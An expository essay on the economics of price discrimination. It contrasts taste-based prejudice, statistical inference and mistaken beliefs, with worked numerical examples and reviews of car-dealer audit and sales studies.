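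Even a monopoly does not fully protect a prejudiced owner, because someone else can buy it. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make this argument about employers. The monopolist with a coefficient of 10 earns 15.75 in profit from each member of the minority but feels 3.5 of displeasure, which leaves a net value of 12.25. An unprejudiced owner would value each member at 16. Any sale price between 12.25 and 16 per member would leave both owners better off, and after the sale the minority would pay 60.

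This mechanism works only if an owner can keep the gain. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) credits this point to the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz and illustrates it with the story of a man named Wax, who had a Communist background. Chicago's city colleges would not hire him, but when he worked in advertising, neither his clients nor a later employer seemed to care. Nobody owned the colleges, so nobody's income fell when they turned away a good applicant. This is a single anecdote about politics, but the same reasoning would apply to a public housing office or a university that sets fees.

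### How the gap might survive

Becker called it a mistake to think that his analysis made discrimination disappear in the long run. He said that whether unprejudiced employers drive out the others depends on how many unprejudiced employers there are and how firms' costs change as they grow. If a shop's costs rise when it takes on more customers, the few unprejudiced owners cannot serve the whole minority at a price of 20. This reply holds only while unprejudiced newcomers are scarce.

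Barriers to entry, such as a licence or patent, can also let existing sellers go on charging the minority more. But the owner could still sell the business, as the buyout argument requires, so barriers fully protect prejudiced pricing only if owners will not sell.

#### Prejudice that goes with the owner

Charles and Guryan point out that Arrow's argument leaves out what happens to prejudiced employers after they shut down. Such an employer becomes an employee, perhaps working beside the Black colleagues he had avoided as a boss, so he may prefer to stay in business at a lower profit. A shopkeeper who dislikes minority customers could likewise end up serving them for a wage. This argument also depends on how segregated workplaces are, since an owner who can find a job in an all-white firm has no such reason to stay in business.

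Another reply, which Charles and Guryan attribute to Matthew Goldberg's 1982 model, treats prejudice as nepotism, or favouritism towards one's own group, instead of dislike of another. Suppose the monopolist enjoys each sale to the majority as if it brought in an extra 10. The halfway rule then gives a majority price of (100 + 20 − 10)/2 = 55, and the minority pays 60. The gap is again 5 and the money profit per member of the majority is again 15.75, but the owner's pleasure now raises the total to 20.25. An unprejudiced buyer would pay only 16 per member of the majority for the shop, so the owner keeps it. This favouritism can last as long as the owner is willing to give up the extra profit.

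#### Search costs

The most developed reply drops the assumption that people can find the best offer without spending time or money. Black (1995), in *Discrimination in an Equilibrium Search Model*, showed that minority workers can earn less even when only unprejudiced firms hire them, as long as some other firms are prejudiced against them. His model applies to buyers with little change.

Suppose a buyer must spend 2 to visit a shop. Each product suits each buyer differently, so a buyer learns only on arrival what the good is worth to them, and this value can fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Every sale still costs 20. Buyers either accept the shop's price or go on searching, and what they expect to gain from searching is their outside option. No one will pay more than 100 minus this outside option, so the halfway rule becomes

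price = (100 − outside option + 20)/2.

For majority buyers, the outside option is worth 40. Every shop charges them 40, and they buy when the good is worth at least 80 to them. One visit in five ends in a sale, which leaves the buyer 10 better off on average than searching further, so the expected gain from a visit equals its cost.

If 36 per cent of shops refuse to serve the minority, a minority buyer wastes many visits, so searching is worth only 30. Shops willing to serve the minority can therefore charge (100 − 30 + 20)/2 = 45. The minority pays 5 more than the majority, even though no shop that sells to it dislikes it. Each minority buyer loses 10 in total, twice the price gap, because minority buyers also settle for goods that suit them less and make more wasted trips. Black similarly concluded that the gap in pay understates the harm to workers.

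The effect is sensitive to both the share of shops that refuse and the cost of a visit. If only a tenth of shops refused, the minority would pay about 41. If a visit cost 0.02, as it might on a website, the prices would be 22 and 22.5.

Lang and Lehmann find two weaknesses in the model of the labour market. The first is that prejudiced firms still make less profit, so enough unprejudiced newcomers would drive them out. Black avoids this by assuming that the skill of running a business is scarce, so prejudiced owners can use what they earn from that skill to cover the profit they lose. The second is that the model needs a lot of prejudice to explain unemployment as well as wages. Lang and Lehmann calculate that a wage gap of 10 per cent is possible if a tenth of firms refuse to hire Black workers. But to explain why Black men also stay unemployed longer, at least a quarter of job openings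 would have to be closed to them, which Lang and Lehmann think is unrealistic.

Lang, Manove and Dickens (2012), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, need much less prejudice to explain a wage gap. In their model, firms advertise a wage, workers choose where to apply, and a firm with several equally good applicants can pick any of them. If firms break ties in favour of white applicants, Black workers do better to apply for low-wage jobs, where they will meet few white rivals. A slight preference can therefore lead to a large wage gap. Renting a flat works similarly, since landlords advertise a rent and then choose among applicants. Black tenants who expect to lose every tie would apply for flats that are overpriced enough to put white tenants off.

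#### Segregation instead of a price gap

Competition may also remove the price gap without removing the prejudice. Becker showed that two completely separate economies with the same mix of skills would pay equal wages, however much the members of one disliked the members of the other. Lang and Lehmann add that if d is a fixed sum per worker, the model allows either a wage gap with almost completely segregated firms or no gap at all. Real workplaces are more mixed, so the simplest version cannot explain the wage gap. A more general version, in which an employer's dislike depends on how many Black workers the firm employs, allows mixed firms.

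Under segregation, hostile shops serve only the majority, other shops serve everyone, and all charge 20. A researcher who compared prices would find no discrimination. Minority buyers would still have fewer shops to choose from and further to travel, and some would be refused service.

### When the customers are prejudiced

Becker thought customers and fellow workers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers. He saw no reason to expect competition to remove their prejudice unless the market could separate them from the people they disliked.

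Suppose buyers' valuations of a good are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Buyers dislike dealing with sellers from a certain group, so buying from one feels like paying 10 more than the price. A buyer who values the good at 100 will therefore pay such a seller at most 90. If the seller is a monopolist with a unit cost of 20, the most profitable price is (90 + 20)/2 = 55, whereas a seller they like would charge 60. The disliked seller makes 12.25 per potential customer, and the liked one makes 16.

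The seller did nothing to cause this loss of 3.75, which is much larger than the 0.25 that a prejudiced seller gives up. A rival cannot make money by being fair either, because the prejudice is part of the demand that every seller faces.

Competition can help disliked sellers only by matching them with less prejudiced buyers. If liked sellers charge 20, a disliked seller would have to charge a prejudiced buyer 10, which is below cost. Disliked sellers will therefore look for unprejudiced buyers. If there are enough of these buyers, everyone pays 20. If there are too few, disliked sellers must cut their prices until some mildly prejudiced buyers switch to them, and so they earn less. The most hostile buyers go on paying 20 elsewhere, and the discount they turn down is Becker's measure of their prejudice.

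A firm that employs salespeople has the same incentives. If its customers are worth 16 each when a liked assistant serves them and 12.25 when a disliked one does, an owner with no prejudice will hire the disliked assistant only at lower pay, or for work out of the customers' sight. Lang and Lehmann expect this sorting to push Black workers into jobs without customer contact. An owner who ignored the customers' wishes would make less money, so competition here hurts the fair employer, whereas Arrow's argument implies that it hurts prejudiced ones.

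Customers can also dislike one another. CCCOnline's *The Economics of Discrimination*, a textbook chapter, describes research by the economist Lisa Cook on segregated businesses in the United States. Cook found that owners separated or turned away Black customers because white customers wanted them to, and did so less when there were fewer white consumers. In the example, suppose that each sale to the minority drives away majority trade worth 10 in profit. Each of those sales then costs the shop 30, and an owner who cares only about money will charge 65. The prejudiced monopolist chose the same price, but here it maximises money profit, so an unprejudiced buyer who took over the shop could not earn more by charging 60.

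Pricing software would respond to customers' prejudice in the same way. Given sales records from the disliked sellers, it would estimate that demand falls to zero at a price of 90 instead of 100 and recommend charging 55. On a platform such as Airbnb, where guests can see a host's name and photograph, two hosts with identical flats could receive different recommended prices because guests are prejudiced against one of them.

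## What does Phelps's statistical theory predict about prices?

Even when a seller, its staff and its customers are all unprejudiced, the seller may charge two groups different prices because it cannot see what each customer will cost to serve or would pay. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) described how employers with a similar problem rely on what they know about an applicant's group. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for unequal treatment that results from using group membership to guess something unobserved about a person.

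Phelps compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or go out. A traveller who always goes out will sometimes miss a better meal at the hotel, but the rule makes sense if finding out about the restaurants takes enough time or money and the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. Likewise, an employer who cares only about profit may favour white or male applicants if it believes they are better workers on average and finds it too expensive to investigate each applicant.

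The employer might believe this because of its own experience with the two groups. It might also think that Black people and women grow up disadvantaged because others are hostile to them. In that case, prejudice elsewhere in society leads an unprejudiced employer to discriminate. McCrate (2006), in *Why Racial Stereotyping Doesn’t Just Go Away*, points to honesty and work ethic as traits that suit the theory, because employers say these matter more than skills but cannot easily observe them.

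### Weighing a signal against a group average

In Phelps's model the employer gives each applicant a test. The score y equals the applicant's true quality q plus an error u that averages zero:

y = q + u.

The employer also knows α, the average quality of the applicant's group. In the notation of Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, the best guess of q is

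best guess = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(u)).

Var(q) is the variance of true quality within the group, and Var(u) is the variance of the test's errors. The weight γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the test is. If the test makes no errors, γ is 1 and the group average doesn't affect the guess. If the test gives no information about quality, γ is 0 and every member of the group gets the same guess.

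If the employer starts at the group average and moves a fraction g of the way towards the applicant's score, the true quality exceeds its guess by (1 − g)(q − α) − gu. With a larger g, the guess reflects more of the applicant's difference from the group average but also more of the test's error. The average squared gap between the guess and the true quality is (1 − g)²Var(q) + g²Var(u), which is smallest when g equals γ.

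Phelps considered two ways groups might differ. In his Case 1, one group has lower average quality but γ is the same for both, so the employer's guess is lower for members of that group at every score. In Case 2, quality varies more within one group, which raises γ for that group and gives its members' scores more weight. Phelps assumed that quality varies more among Black applicants. At high enough scores, the employer in his model then prefers a Black applicant to a white applicant with the same score, even if Black applicants have lower average quality.

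Phelps added briefly that the test might instead be noisier for Black applicants, which lowers γ for them and can reverse the pattern. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, a survey by Fang and Moro (2010), presents the noisier test as Case 2, and most later extensions start from it.

### Prices based on expected cost

Phelps's article does not deal with prices, but his formula can describe risk-based pricing with little change. In this reconstruction, q is the cost of a customer's insurance claims over a year, and y is an estimate of it from the customer's own record. Insurers compete, so each customer pays the best guess of their cost.

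Suppose one group costs 100 per member on average and another costs 140, and γ is 0.5 for both. Two customers, one from each group, have identical records that point to a cost of 120. The customer from the low-cost group pays 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 110, and the customer from the high-cost group pays 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 120 = 130.

The groups pay 100 and 140 on average, so each covers its own claims, but an individual's price can differ from their cost. Suppose two people will each cost 120 and their records are right on average. The one in the low-cost group can expect to pay 110 and the one in the high-cost group 130. These prices violate Strack and Yang's condition that customers who cost the same to serve should face the same distribution of prices, even though every price is an accurate estimate. More accurate records narrow the gap. With a γ of 0.9, the two people could expect to pay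 118 and 122.

Now suppose both groups cost 120 on average, but the records are more reliable for one group than for the other. For example, true costs might have a variance of 400 in both groups, while the errors have a variance of 100 in the first group and 600 in the second. γ is then 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

| Cost suggested by the customer's record | Price with reliable records (γ = 0.8) | Price with noisy records (γ = 0.4) |
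|---|---|---|
| 90 | 96 | 108 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 150 | 144 | 132 |
| Group average | 120 | 120 |

Noisy records move prices closer to the average. Customers with good records pay 12 more if they belong to the group with noisy records, and customers with bad records pay 12 less. Lending to people with short credit histories might work this way, because a lender has little reason to trust either good or bad signs.

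### Prices based on willingness to pay

Group membership can also help a seller guess what a buyer would pay. The monopolist in the base example knows that values run up to 100 in group A and 80 in group B, but not where a particular buyer falls in that range. Its γ in the formula is therefore 0, and it charges 60 and 50. Ordinary third-degree price discrimination is thus a form of statistical discrimination whenever the trait the seller observes is group membership. Student discounts use the same kind of guess. A seller with a γ of 1 knows each buyer's value and can practise first-degree price discrimination, so group membership adds no information.

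Personalised pricing corresponds to a γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the average value is 50 in one group and 70 in another, γ is 0.5, and a buyer's browsing suggests a value of 60. The seller guesses 55 if the buyer is in the first group and 65 if the buyer is in the second. If true values are spread evenly from 35 below the guess to 35 above it, a simplification of the bell curve in Phelps's model, the highest possible values are 90 and 100. With a cost of 20, the halfway rule gives prices of 55 and 60.

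A difference of 10 in the monopolist's guesses produces a price gap of only 5, whereas the competing insurers passed on the whole difference. The monopolist's gap comes entirely from its margin, not from any difference in cost. The shops in Black's search model make the same kind of guess when they charge minority buyers more.

Accurate guesses of this kind raise the seller's profit. If groups A and B are the same size and the seller must charge everyone the same price, its best price is about 54 and it makes 13.35 per buyer. With separate prices of 60 and 50, it makes 13.63 per buyer, or 2 per cent more.

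### Is it discrimination if each group pays its average?

Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, economists at the University of Wisconsin, denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination. On their definition, a group suffers discrimination when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity. In both of Phelps's cases, each group's average pay equals its average productivity. Workers with the same test score may earn different amounts, but employers pay for productivity, and the score is only an indicator of it.

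Their earlier draft, Aigner and Cain (1974), *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, tests whether employers pay workers less than their expected contribution and whether a group's total pay is out of proportion to its total output. Neither happens in Phelps's cases. Aigner and Cain argued that equal pay for equal scores would be unfair in Case 1 because it would underpay the more productive group. Similarly, if an insurer charged 120 to both customers with identical records, the customer from the low-cost group would pay 10 more than people like them cost on average.

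Aigner and Cain also questioned Phelps's assumptions. They thought it implausible that a test would be more reliable for Black applicants, because researchers had found that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted Black students' college grades less well than white students'. Where one group really is less productive on average, they placed the discrimination in earlier schooling and training, not in the hiring decision.

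A third argument concerns the common complaint that statistical discrimination judges people by their group instead of their own traits. Aigner and Cain asked whether someone's age or test score is their own trait or just places them in a group with others of the same age or score. Every prediction puts people into categories, such as a race or everyone who buys infant formula with fast delivery. On this view, only the accuracy of the categories matters.

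This is a good objection to treating all prediction as discrimination, but the group averages hide individual losses. A customer who pays 108 instead of 96 is not compensated when another customer in the same group pays 132 instead of 144. The averages settle the question only if discrimination is a wrong done to groups rather than to individuals. Phelps did not claim to know how much discrimination was statistical, but he wrote, "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

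### How noisy signals can raise a group's average price

Aigner and Cain later changed the model so that two equally productive groups could receive unequal average pay. In their version, the employer dislikes uncertainty and offers less to workers whose productivity it knows less well. After the employer sees the score, the remaining variance of true quality is Var(q)(1 − γ).

In the insurance example, this variance is 80 for the group with reliable records and 240 for the group with noisy ones. If insurers add 0.05 to the price for each unit of variance, the groups pay 124 and 132 on average. Both groups cost insurers the same on average, so the second group pays 8 more only because its costs are harder to predict.

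Aigner and Cain thought the observed gaps in pay, perhaps 10 to 30 per cent for the same schooling, were too large for risk aversion to explain. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers. The firms that mind uncertainty least will bid for the workers whom others undervalue, and a large enough pay gap gives someone a reason to design a better test. Their objection is even stronger for insurance, because insurers are in the business of pooling risks.

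Cutoffs can hurt the less predictable group even if nobody minds uncertainty. Suppose an insurer offers a special tariff only to customers with an expected cost below 100. Its estimates for the group with noisy records cluster around the average of 120, so about 6 per cent of that group qualify, compared with 13 per cent of the group with reliable records. Aigner and Cain describe a hiring version, which they credit to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. Fang and Moro report a related result by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch: as the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that every job goes to the group employers can judge more accurately approaches one.

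Noisy signals harm a group when sellers pick out the best customers, but protect it when sellers screen out the worst. For example, an insurer that turns away only customers with an expected cost above 140 would refuse 13 per cent of the group with reliable records and 6 per cent of the group with noisy ones.

The economists Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz offered another reply in 1983. In their model, workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and members of the group with the noisier test invest less because employers reward them less for it. Customers might respond in the same way. Suppose a driver can cut their own expected claims by x by spending time and effort worth x²/40. The insurer gives the driver's record a weight of γ, so each unit of reduction lowers the price by only γ. The driver's best choice is x = 20γ, which is 16 for the group with reliable records and 8 for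 the other. Both groups started with an average cost of 120, but their average costs are now 104 and 112, and competing insurers will charge them those amounts on average.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In all these replies, one group sends noisier signals from the start. Kenneth Arrow, who arrived at the statistical theory independently, did not need this difference. In *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 working paper published in 1973, he explained how employers' beliefs about two identical groups could differ and still be correct.

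In Phelps's model, as Fang and Moro describe it, a firm has skilled and unskilled jobs, and anyone can do the unskilled ones. To find out whether a worker is skilled, the firm must pay for a test. Competition leaves the firm with no profit, so the cost of testing comes out of the skilled wage. If a skilled worker produces 100, each test costs 10 and half of a group is skilled, the firm must test two people on average for every skilled worker it finds, and can pay 80. If only a fifth of the group is skilled, it must test five and can pay 50.

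Workers train if the extra wage covers the cost of training. Suppose unskilled jobs pay 40 and, in each group, a fifth of workers could train at a cost of 10 or less and half could train at a cost of 40 or less. If firms expect half of a group to be skilled, the skilled wage is 80, so training raises pay by 40 and half of the group trains. If firms expect a fifth to be skilled, the skilled wage is 50, so training raises pay by 10 and a fifth trains, which means either expectation is self-fulfilling.

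Fang and Moro point out a gap in Arrow's model. The firm pays nothing to workers who fail the test, so untrained workers should never apply for skilled jobs when unskilled ones pay 40. Borjas and Goldberg added that Arrow implicitly assumed a perfect test, which left out differences in how well tests predict for each group.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) gives a more careful version. Employers see a noisy signal of whether a worker has trained and use it to assign the worker to a better or worse job. They set a higher standard for a group they expect to be less qualified. This lowers the group's payoff from training, so fewer of its members train. Each job pays everyone the same wage, and the discrimination is in who gets the better job.

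The price version again involves insurance, this time with an inspection. A careful customer costs the insurer 100 a year and a careless one costs 200. Insurers cannot see how careful anyone is, but 80 per cent of careful customers pass the inspection, as do 40 per cent of careless ones. In each of two groups of customers, taking care costs 5 for 10 per cent of people, 15 for 40 per cent and 30 for the remaining 50 per cent. Insurers expect 50 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other to be careful.

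| | Insurers expect 50% to be careful | Insurers expect 10% to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Price after passing | 133 | 182 |
| Price after failing | 175 | 196 |
| Expected saving from taking care | 17 | 6 |
| Share who take care | 50% | 10% |

In the group that insurers distrust, most people who pass the inspection do so by luck, so passing earns a discount of only 14. Taking care raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, which saves about 6 on average, so only the tenth of the group for whom care costs 5 take it. The insurers' beliefs about both groups are correct, and customers who pass the same inspection pay 133 in the trusted group and 182 in the distrusted group. If insurers trusted the second group as much as the first, its members would pay 40 less on average and spend about 6 more on precautions.

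In Coate and Loury's model, an employer who understood the trap could not end it alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. The same is true of insurers if customers must form their habits before they meet an insurer. But if an insurer could sign up the distrusted group in advance, at prices of 133 and 175, half of them would take care and the insurer would cover its costs. The trap is therefore more plausible for reputations that people build over years, such as a credit history, than for next year's car insurance.

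Coate and Loury found that affirmative action must break the pattern under some conditions but makes matters worse under others. Employers who have to promote both groups at the same rate may lower the standard for the group whose skills they doubt. Members of that group then have less reason to train, so employers continue to doubt their skills.

### Mistaken beliefs

Phelps's formula gives a good guess only if the seller has the right group averages and the right γ. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) use that term for unequal treatment that comes from wrong beliefs about groups. They describe two broad sources of these beliefs. People may exaggerate real differences, as when someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states concludes that most Floridians are old. People may also lack information, as when an employer has an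 accurate view of two groups in the whole population but doesn't realise that only the ablest members of one group apply.

Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 80 in two groups, each sale costs 20, and the monopolist wrongly believes that one group's values run up to 100. It charges that group 60 instead of 50. At that price, 25 per cent of the group buy, and the seller makes 10 per member instead of the 11.25 it would make at 50. The seller reasons as in ordinary statistical discrimination, but the higher price reduces its profit.

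A seller with correct beliefs and a discrimination coefficient of 20 would also charge 60, since (80 + 20 + 20)/2 = 60. A seller who believed that values ran up to 90 and had a coefficient of 10 would charge the same. Aigner and Cain noted earlier that a persistent mistake is analytically equivalent to a taste for discrimination. Bohren and colleagues show that researchers who assume accurate beliefs will mistake such errors for prejudice. They reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, but fewer than 7 per cent tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

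Their own experiment shows how large the difference can be. Some participants answered a set of questions, and others acted as employers, stating the most they would pay to hire each of 20 people based on short profiles. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. Americans had scored slightly better than Indians, though the difference was not statistically significant, so a researcher who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that they disliked Americans. But when asked, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse. After learning the groups' real average scores, they made offers to ten more workers, and these offers shifted in the direction that corrected the mistake. The setting was artificial, so the experiment provides little evidence of how common such errors are among real sellers.

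Sellers can often find their mistakes in their sales records. The monopolist above expected 40 per cent of the group to buy at a price of 60, but would see that only 25 per cent did. A mistake lasts longer when it stops a firm from collecting the evidence that would correct it. A lender that refuses a group never learns how many of its members would have repaid, and Bohren and colleagues note that even a perfectly rational employer may stop learning if hiring people to learn about them costs too much. Pricing software can have the same problem if it trains only on customers whom the seller accepted.

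### What competition does to each kind of gap

In Becker's theory, a prejudiced seller gives up profit, and unprejudiced rivals can gain by serving the customers it overcharges. Accurate statistical discrimination raises profit, so competition can force sellers to practice it even if they would rather not.

If half of the customers whose records point to a cost of 120 come from each group, an insurer that dislikes using group membership can charge them all 120 and cover its costs as long as they all stay. But a rival can offer 115 to those in the low-cost group, who cost 110 on average, and make an average of 5 on each. The first insurer then keeps only customers from the high-cost group, who cost 130 on average, and loses an average of 10 per policy. It must raise its price to about 130. Further competition lowers the low-cost group's price to 110, which restores the gap of 20 between the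 two groups' prices.

Competition removes the price gap that value-based pricing creates between groups. If several sellers undercut each other on an identical product that costs each of them 20 to supply, the price falls to 20 for both groups, and a seller gains nothing from knowing which group would pay more. This gap closes because the margin disappears, whereas competition removes Becker's gap for a different reason. A gap that persists among many competing sellers is more likely to reflect costs, or beliefs about costs.

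Aigner and Cain also expected competition to make mistakes unprofitable. They found persistent errors even harder to believe in than persistent prejudice, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money it loses. An insurer that overestimates a group's costs loses those customers to better-informed rivals, and one that underestimates them attracts customers who cost more than they pay. This argument fails if every firm makes the same mistake, which could easily happen if they all buy their estimates from the same supplier.

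Competition can also narrow a price gap that reflects accurate statistics, because it gives insurers a reason to collect more data about individuals. The customer in the high-cost group who will cost 120 can expect to pay 130, so a rival with enough data to recognise this person could charge 125 and still make 5. As better data raises γ, the group average counts for less.

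## Can prejudice be told apart from inference in the prices people pay?

Better data about individuals should shrink a price gap caused by inference but not affect one caused by dislike. Differences like this matter because economists can seldom tell the cause of a gap from prices alone. They call this an identification problem, because several causes would produce the same data.

### Where the predictions differ

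Suppose each sale costs the seller 20, and consider three explanations for why it charges one group 60 and another 50.

- Dislike: values run up to 80 in both groups, and the seller has a discrimination coefficient of 20 against the first.
- Correct inference: the first group's values run up to 100 and the second's up to 80, and the seller knows it.
- Mistaken inference: values run up to 80 in both groups, but the seller believes the first group's run up to 100.

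| | Dislike | Correct inference | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices to the two groups | 60 and 50 | 60 and 50 | 60 and 50 |
| Share of the first group that buys | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Profit per member of the first group if its price falls to 50 | Rises from 10 to 11.25 | Falls from 16 to 15 | Rises from 10 to 11.25 |
| Prices after buyers show they value the good at no more than 60 | 50 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

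A trial price cut identifies the seller who infers correctly, because only that seller loses money by it. Separating dislike from error takes information about the buyer. If buyers visibly turn down another shop's price of 60, a seller who was guessing from the group no longer has any reason to treat the two groups differently, while a seller who dislikes the first group still charges that group 10 more. A researcher would need both tests to tell correct inference, error and dislike apart.

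Competition is a less reliable guide. It removes price gaps based on willingness to pay only if buyers can easily compare sellers, and a gap that persists under competition may reflect either a dislike that all the sellers share or a difference in costs. The researcher therefore has to know the costs and how easily buyers can switch sellers.

A seller's records would show how many people in each group buy and how much each sale earns. Outsiders usually see only prices, so many researchers have sent in their own buyers.

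### Paired buyers at Chicago car dealers

The best-known study of this kind is Ayres and Siegelman's *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995). They trained 38 testers to bargain from a script and assigned pairs of them to 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. One tester in each pair was a white man, and the other was a white woman, a black woman or a black man. The two bargained separately for the same model, usually within a few days of each other. All the testers were aged 28 to 32, had similar schooling and clothes, drove similar rented cars and told the dealer that they could arrange their own financing. The testers did not know that a second tester would visit or that the study concerned discrimination.

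Each tester waited for the dealer's first offer and countered with the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost for the car. Some testers then split the difference between the two sides' last offers. Others raised their offer each time by a fifth of the gap between it and the sticker price. A test ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining, and no tester bought a car.

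| Testers | Tests | Dealer's profit at first offer | Dealer's profit at final offer | Final gap from white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 white men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | |
| 7 white women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $92 |
| 8 black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| 5 black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

The gaps are statistically significant for black testers but not for white women. In 43.5 per cent of the pairs, the first offer to the white man, before any haggling, was better than the final offer to his partner.

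These averages come from a small number of testers, including only five black men, though Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that individual testers' habits drove the results. White men also got the best offers in a smaller Chicago test published in 1991, but a different group got the worst. According to Ayres (1995), in *Further Evidence of Discrimination*, dealers in that test asked black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and black men for more than twice.

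Scripted tests can be used to show that dealers treat people differently, but not why, so Ayres and Siegelman searched their records for signs of prejudice and of inference. If owners disliked black customers, black testers should have done better at black-owned dealerships. They did not, though the researchers could identify only nine such dealerships. The salesperson's race and sex made no significant difference either. Salespeople spent longer with the other testers than with white men (40.8 minutes against 36.2), which would be surprising if they disliked dealing with those testers. Ayres and Siegelman also found it hard to imagine that a white salesman would need an extra $1,000 to put up with 45 minutes of negotiation.

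The evidence on customers' prejudice was less clear. Dealers' final offers to black testers were about $600 lower in all-black neighbourhoods than in all-white ones. This is consistent with dealers worrying about what white customers thought, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Dealers also made hostile remarks about race or sex in about 4 per cent of the tests.

Other details are consistent with dealers inferring what buyers would pay. Dealers were more than two and a half times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got there as they were to ask white men, and the answer helps to show whether a buyer can easily go elsewhere. They opened at the full sticker price with 29 per cent of the other testers and 9 per cent of white men. A possible reason is that 61 per cent of black respondents to a consumer survey from the period thought the sticker price was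 not negotiable, compared with 31 per cent of white respondents.

Two results count against a simple explanation based on inference. Black testers who went to suburban dealers, showing that they could shop around, did no better there. Every tester's first counteroffer was also the dealer's own cost, which an uninformed buyer would be unlikely to know. A dealer who had quoted a black man a high price because he assumed the man knew little should then have come down further than usual, but black men received the smallest concessions of any group.

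Ayres and Siegelman thought that inference might explain the dealers' conduct better than dislike, but concluded that the data "do not strongly support any single theory of discrimination". Their design could support little more than that. They randomised which dealership each tester visited, but they did not vary what the dealer knew about the tester, as they would need to do to separate the theories.

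### What car buyers actually paid

*Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases* (Goldberg, 1996) used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to study sales rather than final offers to testers. It found no sign that the buyer's own characteristics explained the size of the dealer's discount. The discount did depend on the car's model, the region and the type of purchase, such as whether it was the buyer's first car or included a trade-in.

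Lecture notes from NYU Stern reproduce her estimates for 1,279 purchases. The average discount for minority men differed from that for comparable white men by $275, with a standard error of about $264. In a sample of this size, the average gap would have to exceed roughly $500 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so her result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it first appears.

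Goldberg did find that minority men's discounts ranged more widely, by about $784 at one end and, less certainly, by $453 at the other. She used this to reconcile her findings with the Chicago tests. Suppose, for example, that a good costs the seller 20 and everyone in one group values it at 50. In a second group, six people in ten value it at 25 and four in ten at 80, which averages 47. The most profitable fixed price is 50 for the first group and 80 for the second, where it earns 24 per member, against 5 at a price of 25. A seller who can haggle might open at 80 with the second group, sell to those who accept, and drop to 25 for those who hold out. That group then hears a much higher opening price but pays less on average, 47 against 50.

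Ayres and Siegelman had raised the same possibility, and some dealers seem to rely on a few very profitable buyers. They say a dealership may earn up to half of its profit from a tenth of its sales. But the argument explains first offers better than final ones, because the black testers in Chicago kept bargaining just as the white men did and the gap remained in the final offers.

A much larger dataset later contradicted Goldberg's finding of no average gap. *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2001) studied 671,468 purchases at 3,562 dealerships, using surnames and the make-up of each buyer's neighbourhood to estimate race. For identical cars, black buyers paid 2.0 per cent (about $460) more than white buyers, and Hispanic buyers paid 2.3 per cent (about $530) more. The gap for black buyers was less than half of what the Chicago tests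 found for black men.

Scott Morton and colleagues then added controls to see how much of the gap remained.

| What the comparison holds constant, besides the car | Black buyers' premium | Hispanic buyers' premium |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neighbourhood nor search costs | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Neighbourhood income, education, occupation and wealth | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| The same, among buyers who traded in a car | 0.8% | 0.6% |

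The trade-in serves as a measure of search costs, because someone who already has a car can visit more dealers. On these figures, about 65 per cent of the premium comes from differences in income, education and search costs. Credit risk does not seem to explain the rest, since the premium was nearly the same for buyers who took no finance from the dealer. Minority buyers were also not simply using more expensive dealerships.

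The part of a racial price gap that disappears when a researcher controls for income and search costs may still reflect discrimination, because dealers may have used race to guess those characteristics. Scott Morton and colleagues quote two legal scholars, Keith Hylton and Vincent Rougeau, who warned that if race is a good proxy for the information a researcher collects, collecting more of it will make less evidence of discrimination appear. Researchers also cannot tell from sales records alone whether dealers treated buyers differently or the buyers bargained differently.

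Chandra, Gulati and Sallee later found that buyers' characteristics account for at least 20 per cent of the variation in what people pay for identical new cars. Buyers paid more the older they were, and older women paid the most.

### Changing what the seller knows

The second half of Scott Morton and colleagues' study comes closer to a test of information. Some buyers had asked for a quote through Autobytel.com, a website that passed requests to a local dealer, who replied with a price by phone or e-mail. Using the site offset all of the minority premium for Hispanic buyers and, depending on the method, at least 60 per cent of it for black buyers.

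Dealers received each buyer's name and address and could often guess their race. Scott Morton and colleagues therefore concluded that dealers do not set prices by race, and that minority buyers pay more offline because people with less information and higher search costs do worse at haggling. But the same result would be expected if dealers did make inferences from race. A request through the website shows that the buyer has looked up prices, whatever their race, so the dealer no longer needs the group average. This makes the finding stronger evidence against dislike than against inference.

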